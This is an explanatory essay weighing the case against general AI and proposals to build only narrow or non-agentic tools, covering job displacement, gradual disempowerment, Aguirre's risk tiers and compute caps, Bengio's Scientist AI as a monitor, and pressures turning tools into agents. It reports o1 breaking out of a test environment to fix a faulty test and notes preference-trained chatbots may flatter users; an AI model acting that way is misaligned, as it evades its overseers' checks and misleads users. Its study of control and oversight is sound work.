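The evidence so far concerns today's AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, use American payroll records up to June 2026. They find no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and has grown by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore

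$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

below where it would be if it had kept pace. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly complements workers, employment is flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson's theory predicts this pattern, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show smaller gaps.

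Even if the theory is correct, it does not lead Brynjolfsson to reject general AI. He wants governments to remove the incentives that favour replacing people, and says slowing technology down is not the solution. His proposals would be enough if companies could still profit from keeping people involved in the work. But they would do little if general AI became cheaper and better than people at nearly every task, because no plausible change in tax rates would offset so large an advantage.

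### Would governments still serve people they did not need?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole institutions. People influence governments and markets on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers with wages to spend.

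Kulveit and his co-authors think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. By their account, the need for an educated population helped turn autocracies in South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

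General AI could remove these needs one at a time. Taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, so a government could neglect its citizens' skills without losing revenue. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders. AI systems might draft laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI system to understand them. Elections could continue but matter less and less. None of this requires a machine to disobey, so the argument holds even if developers solve the problem of control.

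In the milder outcome, people become richer but lose the ability to direct the economy or the state. In the worst one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

The main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, overstates this evidence by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. But those two countries do support the milder version of the argument, because their citizens are fairly prosperous and have little say in how they are governed.

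### Could ownership, taxes and votes protect people?

One objection is that people could vote themselves a share of the wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that governments could support workers who lose their jobs or pay everyone a basic income, and that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Altman has proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens ownership directly. Amodei thinks a basic income would be only a small part of a solution.

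The example of pensioners gives this objection some support. They produce little, yet democracies treat many of them generously because they vote. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the officials and soldiers who carry out the government's decisions have parents and expect pensions themselves. It is uncertain how long votes would protect people if nobody's work mattered and machines carried out the government's decisions.

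Kulveit and his co-authors reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that pays most people's income has power over them and no longer depends on them for taxes. Brynjolfsson likewise warns that the recipients would have little power to stop someone from taking their share away.

Owning shares has a similar weakness, because property is only as safe as the institutions that enforce it. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "rather unwise" to expect today's property rights to last indefinitely into an age of superintelligence, and quotes Oliver Habryka's point that property has not historically survived changes this large. Some of that debate concerns machines that ignore human law, but even if the machines are obedient, the people who command them could ignore it.

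The outcome is not inevitable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy with well-run institutions long before it found oil. That suggests arranging the sharing early, while governments still need their citizens, which is also why *Position* recommends passing its tax early. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why waiting would be risky. Labour is spread fairly evenly because each person has only one brain, whereas ownership of capital is already concentrated and ownership of AI services even more so, so automation increases inequality by default.

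*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This criticism is fair, because voters who saw their influence slipping might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion before voters intervene. They may be right, but their claim that the loss of influence would be permanent, and might even end in extinction, requires every attempt at correction to fail. Their account of governments' incentives is much more convincing than their prediction of the outcome.

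### Tasks that people should keep

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought some tasks were unsuitable for a machine, however well it performed them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients.

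In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain work, including that of judges and therapists, even if they can. He thought such work calls for wisdom and compassion, which people acquire by living a human life. He considered it obscene to replace a person with a computer in tasks that depend on respect, understanding and love.

Weizenbaum wrote that nobody knew how to make computers wise, but someone might learn how, and that part of his argument would then no longer apply. The rest would, because a defendant may feel entitled to a judge who knows what it is like to lose years of freedom, and making the machine more accurate would not change that. But someone who has no therapist may reasonably prefer a program to nothing. Weizenbaum's argument also restricts only what people may use AI for, so a country could build general AI and still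 require human judges.

The Catholic Church has reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, calls AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It describes human intelligence as belonging to a person with a body who lives in relationships and seeks the truth. The note warns against measuring people's worth by what they can do and repeats Pope Francis's teaching that technology should not increasingly replace human work.

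These two warnings have different implications for general AI. If a person's worth does not depend on ability, a more capable machine can't reduce it. The teaching on work conflicts much more directly with OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Pope Leo XIV went further in *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial working conditions. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and turns people into data points. He also calls for disarming AI before it weakens relationships, critical thinking and peace, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world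 to 'disarm' AI*.

A library summary of Leo XIV's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) quotes him as writing that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of those who design, pay for, regulate and use it. Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* lists subsidiarity among the principles he applies. Subsidiarity is the Catholic teaching that larger bodies should leave decisions to smaller ones wherever the smaller ones can manage them. It would be hard to reconcile with a handful of companies deciding the future of work for everyone.

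Buddhist ethics can lead to a more welcoming view. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* (2020), the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom judges AI by whether it helps to relieve suffering, and holds that a machine should become ethically excellent as it becomes technically excellent. A general AI that met this standard would be welcome, but one that only made its owners richer would fail it, even if it worked perfectly.

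A secular worry is that people would have nothing important left to do. The blog No Set Gauge, quoted in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes the best case as a much richer and more static Norway. Everyone lives well on the proceeds of AI, but the only realistic ambitions are "local social and political games". People without much capital, and perhaps even people with it, have no chance of affecting the wider world.

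Chess partly answers the worry that general AI would make human effort pointless. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still devote their lives to the game because the point is to play. But someone looking for a cure wants patients to recover, and would be wasting twenty years on the search if a machine could find the cure in an afternoon. Many people would happily accept that loss in return for the cure, and plenty already find meaning in friends, children and gardens without expecting to change the world.

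### Did anyone agree to this?

The argument from consent is that a few companies have no right to impose so large a change on everyone without public agreement. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement on the economics of AI, presented in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). One signatory, Yoshua Bengio, also demanded "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces, according to the Associated Press (2026).

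Earlier technologies are a hard test for this argument. Nobody voted for the power loom, and the earnings of British handloom weavers fell by two thirds in the early nineteenth century. Factories hired children and unmarried women for low pay in dangerous conditions. Nobody voted for ride-hailing apps either, which helped passengers and new drivers but hurt established drivers. Acemoglu and his co-authors report that the number of American taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average.

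If a change needed the agreement of everyone it affected, neither technology would have been permissible, and electricity probably wouldn't have been either. Few people today would accept that conclusion. So anyone making this argument has to identify a feature that distinguishes general AI from the power loom.

Size alone won't do, because the Industrial Revolution changed almost everything. A better candidate is the chance to object later. Factory owners needed workers, so workers could strike, form unions and eventually win the vote and safer conditions. They never agreed to the factories, but they gained some power over how the factories treated them. If general AI removed people's bargaining power, they would have no such second chance. The argument from consent is therefore strongest for someone who already accepts the argument about power. (It is also strong for anyone who thinks the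 systems might escape control, since a company would then be gambling with other people's lives.)

A company could answer that its customers consent by using its products and that lawmakers could stop it at any time. But someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has not agreed to the automation of most work, and many people feel they can't avoid AI anyway. The argument about lawmakers is stronger, though it assumes they understand what is coming and can act in time.

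Countries have sometimes put a technology to the vote. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. A vote on general AI would be harder to arrange because the effects would cross borders. American voters could not consent on behalf of Kenyans, and an American ban would decide the matter for people elsewhere who might have wanted the technology.

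Brynjolfsson's account of free trade suggests that agreement in advance may not be enough either. Economists proposed that countries trade freely and compensate the people who lost out, but the winners gained power and did not compensate them as agreed. A public that agreed to general AI in return for a share of the wealth would want that share secured first.

### The case for general AI on the same grounds

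Supporters can appeal to work, power, dignity and consent as well. Much paid work is dull, exhausting or dangerous, and many people do it only because they need the money. If machines did this work and people kept an income, most of them would gain time and dignity. Brynjolfsson himself lists soaring productivity and more leisure among the benefits of human-like AI.

The strongest argument for general AI may be that it would make expertise cheap. Automation is bad in the example of the mechanic because it makes a skill less scarce, but scarcity is the problem for someone who lives a day's travel from the nearest doctor. Acemoglu and his co-authors note that measuring blood sugar once took extensive expertise, and that automation made it cheap and almost effortless for people with diabetes. General AI could do the same for legal advice, teaching and diagnosis. Experts in rich countries would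 lose some income, but billions of people who could never afford them would gain. Anyone who objects to general AI as unfair has to weigh that against how unfairly doctors are distributed now.

Generality itself may help in a village clinic, which faces unexpected problems all the time. Brynjolfsson writes that systems built for one field often make rapid progress on narrow tasks but fail when something unexpected happens, and that human-like intelligence does best in those situations.

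General AI could also bring cures and abundance. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. The economists' statement, as quoted in Fortune (2026), lists "major gains in living standards" among the opportunities, alongside the risk of large-scale job losses. Workers have not consented to losing their jobs, but a delay also lacks the consent of the patients who would die during it.

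Lower prices would bring some of these benefits to people automatically, even if they owned no shares in AI companies. But someone would have to provide an income every year for people whose work had lost its value. Brynjolfsson concludes that treating people "as ends, and not merely as means", in the philosopher Immanuel Kant's phrase, requires that everyone share in the gains of automation. On that view, general AI could be a great good, provided that people secured their share while employers and governments still needed them.

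## What would it mean to build only narrow tools?

Most people who propose "tools" as an alternative to general AI would mainly restrict how independently a system acts, rather than limit companies to narrow systems. Some would allow a system that understands every subject better than any person does. Proponents also disagree about which systems are dangerous. An ordinary chatbot is harmless by some of their criteria and more worrying than a self-driving car by others.

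### Software that advises and software that acts

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an influential early statement of the idea, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donating to the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The group hoped to design a very powerful AI agent whose goals matched human values. Karnofsky thought this plan had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test it beforehand.

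Karnofsky wanted developers to consider software like Google Maps instead. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his terms, tools and agents both start by using the data they have to calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains that action and its likely effects to the user, while an agent carries it out. If more data would help, a tool can recommend collecting it and let a person decide.

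This definition doesn't depend on how many subjects the software covers. Karnofsky believed that a "tool-AGI" was possible and would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent with the same abilities.

Karnofsky's argument depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the action. They can in a route planner, but a chatbot usually gives its answer directly, without a list of scored options for the user to inspect. He also saw no reason for a tool to trick its user. That is less certain for a chatbot, because developers train it partly on which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer flattery to the truth.

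### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing the single general agent with "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. Together they could do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services on request. No single system would need to have all those abilities or pursue a goal of its own.

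Drexler's main example is translation. An AI translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology to handle every kind of text, perhaps more than any human knows. But its job is to turn one text into another, and ends when the translation is finished. He concludes that broad knowledge does not require broad goals.

He also separates learning from doing. People learn as they work, but a company can train a system centrally, test it and release a version that no longer changes. Self-driving cars can send their driving data to a central developer, which uses millions of miles a day to produce the next version. The car combines several services, such as perception, planning and guidance.

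Drexler's proposal would still let developers build agents for particular tasks. But they would not need a self-improving general agent to make rapid progress, because separate services could automate each part of AI research. He accepts that these services would bring serious risks, since criminals could use them and someone could build a dangerous agent with them. Companies have since built many of their products around a few very general models, so his proposal now looks more like an alternative to current development than a forecast of it.

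### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, offers the most detailed plan. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the worst dangers arise when a system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. People have all three, so a system that also had them could replace people entirely. Aguirre thinks societies can manage systems that have only one or two of these.

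The definitions are in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*:

- A system is strong in autonomy if it performs long, complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 does not.
- It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers did not train it for. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold does not.
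- It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's later model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre's category of "Tool AI" is therefore much broader than narrow tools. It includes general systems that answer questions without acting, and general systems that act but are no more capable than ordinary people. It also includes very capable systems built from several components, provided that people can follow and control what those systems do.

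Aguirre wants that control guaranteed, meaning that there is a figure for how likely it is to fail and a good reason to believe that figure. For some properties, such as a person's ability to shut the system down, he hopes for a mathematical proof. He admits this is very ambitious, since such proofs were practical only for short programs when he wrote.

The plan sorts systems into five tiers. A "safety case" in the table is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

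| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below a set level, plus an off switch that nobody can remove |
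| RT-4 | Any system above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The plan places general AI in RT-3, so a developer could build it by giving the required guarantees. Nobody can give them today, so the plan amounts to a ban until somebody can. The campaign's website, Keep the Future Human, likewise says that such systems must not be built "until we can guarantee they are secure". This position is close to the most common answer about expert-level AI in Bryson Gillette's survey.

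### Who would pay for the damage?

Regulation takes years, so Aguirre wants to change liability law first. Normally a victim has to show that a company was at fault. Under strict liability, which already applies to explosives, the company is responsible even if it was careful. Aguirre would apply this to any advanced system that combined all three properties. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

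A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable. This gives companies a financial reason to limit a system's capability, generality or autonomy.

A system could also qualify by using little computing power, under a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. This exception looks like a mistake. A small but very capable agent could be strong in all three properties and still escape strict liability, though it would need an RT-3 licence once licensing existed. The loophole would grow as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

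### How the computing caps would work

The caps would limit training a system to $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations and running it to $10^{20}$ operations per second, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. According to Aguirre, no AI system had reached the training cap as of March 2025.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Aguirre equates about 1,000 of these chips with $10^{18}$ operations per second, so the whole cluster could perform $10^{20}$. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. The cluster would reach the training cap after

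$$\frac{10^{27}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 289 \text{ days}$$

A million chips would take 29 days, and 1,000 chips would take 79 years. The cap would therefore affect only organisations with enormous clusters.

Companies would have to register training runs above $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold that the cluster of 100,000 chips would pass in under three days. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, so it would have needed registration but used only a fiftieth of what the cap allows. AlphaFold used about 100,000 times less than GPT-4.

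A developer could not avoid the cap by training a small model on the answers of a large one, because the count for the small model would include the computing that went into the large one.

The limit on running speed is meant to stop systems from thinking much faster than people. Aguirre estimates that a model needs about $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second to handle text at human speed, but o3 probably needed around $10^{20}$ to solve difficult puzzles as fast as a person. So the cap would have allowed o3 to reason at about human speed, while a more efficient system could go faster under the same cap.

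Enforcement would rely on the chips. A regulator could license a chip for a limited number of operations, after which it would stop working. The regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

In Aguirre's example, the US government would first ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap. Registration and controls on chips would follow within about a year. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency could lower the caps if better methods made them too loose, or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe.

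Aguirre calls the amount of computing a blunt measure of danger. He expects the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, but thinks they would have to be quite low to prevent general AI. The plan therefore also needs liability and licensing.

### An AI that predicts but does not pursue goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also describe danger as a combination of three properties, but their three are intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system. They argue that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

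A narrow tool has limited intelligence. The proposed "Scientist AI" would keep its general intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. It is meant to be safe because it lacks agency, "not because it lacks general intelligence". The proposal describes building less general systems as an obvious way to reduce the risk, but maintains that people can have the benefits of general systems too.

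The Scientist AI would have two parts. A "world model" would propose theories to explain the available data, and an "inference machine" would use those theories to estimate how likely a given answer to a question was. It would consider many theories at once and give each a weight:

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times 2^{-\text{length}}$$

A theory gains weight if it makes the observed data likely and loses weight for every bit of length. For example, a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times less weight. Even if the longer theory makes the data 100 times more likely, the shorter one is still about ten times more probable. An AI that weights theories this way and averages over them should be less likely to become overconfident in one of them.

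Bengio and colleagues add that a theory containing a hidden goal would take extra bits to describe, so it would be given less weight. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a real neural network would only approximate the formula, and developers would have to check that it had not picked up a goal in some other way. Bengio and colleagues agree that this needs more research.

The system would also treat a written claim as evidence that someone made it, not as fact. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The system would record that the company said this, then separately estimate whether the product was safe. It could therefore learn from dishonest text without imitating it.

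Even a system that only makes forecasts can influence events. Its prediction of an election result, for example, could change how people vote. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a plan.

Bengio and colleagues suggest three uses for Scientist AI. It could help scientists choose experiments, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence. To check another system, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues do not permanently rule out superintelligent agents, since a safe one might be necessary to defend people against a dangerous one.

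In July 2026 LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads this work, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal argument that a system trained in this way can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. But the guarantees apply only to the predictor, and someone could still use it as part of an agent. In the simplest case, a program would repeatedly query the predictor for an agent's next action and then carry out that action.

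In 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated this as a danger to guard against. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that he had come to believe the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If so, the Scientist AI is a possible way to build safer agents as well as an alternative to them.

### No fully autonomous agents

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would draw the line at full autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of control that a program can give to an AI model:

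1. The model produces an output that does not affect what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that programmers have written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts the first four of its five levels of AI agent autonomy, with suitable human control, and opposes the fifth, at which a model writes and runs its own code. At the lower levels, programmers decide which functions exist and can block dangerous ones in advance, but a model at the fifth level can create functions that nobody foresaw.

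To reach this conclusion, they reviewed descriptions of AI agents and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that many risks grow with autonomy, as do some benefits. The review was qualitative and did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

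Mitchell and colleagues do not reject general capability either. They say people should always keep some control over AGI if anyone develops it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise recommends measuring autonomy separately from capability.

### Five systems, five sets of criteria

The table applies each proposal to five systems. Some of the verdicts come directly from the proposals and others follow from their definitions.

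| System | Karnofsky | Drexler | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Tool | Bounded service | Allowed (RT-1) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chess program | Tool if it only suggests moves | Bounded service | Allowed (RT-1) | Allowed as a narrow agent | Allowed |
| Self-driving car | Agent | Several services combined | Allowed (RT-1 or RT-2) | Allowed if the risk is small enough | Allowed |
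| General chatbot that only answers questions | Tool | Allowed for bounded tasks | RT-1, RT-2 or RT-3, depending on the model | Risky if very capable and trained to please | Allowed |
| Autonomous coding agent | Agent | Allowed for bounded tasks | RT-3 if strong in all three properties | Risky; needs a separate AI to check its actions | Opposed if it can run its own code without limits |

The protein predictor and the chess program are both uncontroversial, although the protein predictor far exceeds people at its task. The chess program shows that a system can have a goal and still be harmless. Bengio and colleagues call such a program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but its knowledge is limited to chess and it can only move pieces.

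Most of these proposals would allow self-driving cars, even though the cars can kill people and act without human approval, because they have little ability outside driving and so could not take control of anything much larger than themselves. Aguirre would leave them under existing regulation and ordinary liability. But a car that drove as well as an expert would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence under his definitions, so it would also need registration, a safety case and audits. Mitchell and colleagues would allow even a car with no human driver, since it does not write new code for itself.

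The sharpest disagreement is over the chatbot. Karnofsky and Mitchell would mainly ask what happens to its answer, which a person can read and ignore. Bengio and colleagues would also ask how the company trained the model. They think training a chatbot on human preferences gives it goals, and that it can act on the world by influencing its users.

Aguirre's test depends on what someone could easily turn a chatbot into. GPT-4 was strong only in generality, which would put it in RT-1. The best models of late 2026 match experts at many tasks and also work as agents. A company might offer one of these models only as a chatbot, but the model could still count as strong in all three properties because it would be easy to connect to other software. The company would then have to meet the RT-3 requirements for a product that many people would call a tool.

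Whether the rules would allow the coding agent depends largely on how strictly one reads them. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in their text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition would allow an agent that could not leave its sandbox or change anything outside it without a person's approval. But their list of levels counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would rule out most coding agents, even those that work in a sandbox.

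A developer might argue that a coding agent is narrow because it only writes software. Aguirre's exception for narrow systems requires a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, so an agent built on a general model would probably not qualify. Drexler would be more permissive if the agent had a definite job and people tested the finished program before using it. Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, a Scientist AI could check each change before the agent made it. The agent could then be very capable and work largely by itself, but it could not install a software update that the Scientist AI rated too dangerous.

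## Could narrow tools bring the benefits, and would they stay narrow?

Narrow systems have produced some of AI's most useful results in biology, weather forecasting and medicine, but the famous mathematical proofs of 2026 came from general-purpose models. A policy of building only narrow tools would therefore sacrifice some benefits, though perhaps fewer than its critics suppose. It would also be hard to maintain, because customers want agents, developers can combine narrow systems into general ones, and training keeps getting cheaper.

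### What narrow systems have done

AlphaFold is the best example for supporters of narrow tools. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. Google DeepMind has published AlphaFold's predictions for the shapes of more than 200 million, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3, released that year, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug-like molecules.

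Narrow AI tools have already brought benefits in weather forecasting and cancer screening, without general AI. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast from about four decades of weather records. In 2023 it beat Europe's leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and it makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported mammography screening detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work.

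It is harder to say which kind of system will produce cures. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a small neural network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, a compound that killed drug-resistant bacteria in mice. But finding a promising molecule or predicting a protein's shape is an early step. Developing a drug and getting it approved often takes 10 to 15 years, so a drug that began with AlphaFold's first predictions would usually still be in development. General models good enough to help with research are newer still, so the record of finished cures is too short to favour either kind.

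In *Engineering the future*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that people can get almost everything they want from tools. For example, physicists don't need an AI physicist because they can use better tools themselves. He admits that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". His claim is easier to defend because his "tools" include general models that only give advice.

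### Did the mathematical proofs need a general model?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

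These results are not easy to use yet. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that no paper explains the proof's 17 million lines. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement. Human experts have made more progress with that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

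A specialised system might have found such proofs too. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because companies spend far more on general models. A system that did only mathematics could also learn unusually well by itself, since Lean can check its proofs. But AlphaProof relied on a general model to translate problems into Lean, and research mathematics also involves reading papers and combining ideas from distant fields. General skills probably helped, although nobody has tested this by giving a mathematics-only system the same resources.

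The Riemann proof is a much weaker argument against limits on autonomy. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge, by his own account, began with an easier setting and then steered the work towards one in which two ideas could be combined. Claude supplied a vital idea near the end. A person directed the work, a general model contributed ideas and a narrow program checked the result. Most proposals for tools would allow that arrangement.

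By Aguirre's account, no AI system had reached his computing cap of $10^{27}$ operations by March 2025. But *Trends in AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a company whose largest model was at a quarter of the cap in March 2025 would have exceeded it within 11 months.

### Why a tool might become an agent

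In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued against Karnofsky's hope that developers would settle for software that only advises. The title refers figuratively to two pressures on the people who build and buy AI.

Speed is one reason to remove people from the work, because human checks take up a larger share of the time as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which a person spends checking the result. If AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, and the check takes 60 of them. Removing the person would have saved only a tenth of the time at the start, but would now make the work about 12 times faster. In some fields, the person also starts to make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. By about 2007, players were losing games through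 their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

The other pressure is that agents can learn and reason better than tools. A medical trial that stops when the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Similarly, an agent can choose the most informative data, spend longer on hard questions and look up what it doesn't know. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

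This second argument depends on a very broad idea of action. Gwern counts "attention", the mechanism by which a neural network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input, as an action, but a chatbot can do that without being able to send an email. Some useful actions, such as running an experiment, affect the outside world, but a tool could perform the many that don't.

Drexler gives the best reply to the argument about speed. He accepts that people will hand over decisions in missile guidance and financial trading, where seconds matter. But he expects them to keep control of strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose. American nuclear strategy, for instance, took decades to develop, even though it provides for a very fast response. In medical research, the law already requires human oversight,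 so the time spent on it is part of the work.

Drexler also expects little demand for a single general agent, because customers want particular jobs done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem.

The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Gwern's argument. Companies now sell agents that write software, do office work and order groceries. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, even if its makers don't want that. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test.

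Drexler was right that most agents would do limited jobs while people chose the larger aims, though people may keep control only until agents become better at strategy. He seems to have underestimated the demand for generality, since companies now use the same general models for many different jobs. He did write that AGI would probably arrive "unless actively prevented". His argument gives little reason to expect the market to keep AI narrow, but some reason to think that a law against general agents might mean giving up less than people fear.

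### How narrow parts can make a general system

Drexler's self-driving car combines separate services, and the same approach can produce something much broader. Suppose a laboratory owns five narrow programs, one each for searching scientific papers, designing molecules, writing code, controlling robots and analysing results. A sixth program takes a request for a new antibiotic, splits it into tasks, sends each to the right program and uses the results to decide what to do next. Together the six can run a research project from start to finish, although none of the first five is general. With enough parts, such a system could do most kinds of mental work.

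Drexler recommends building AI this way because people can test the parts separately and use rival systems to check each other. But he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

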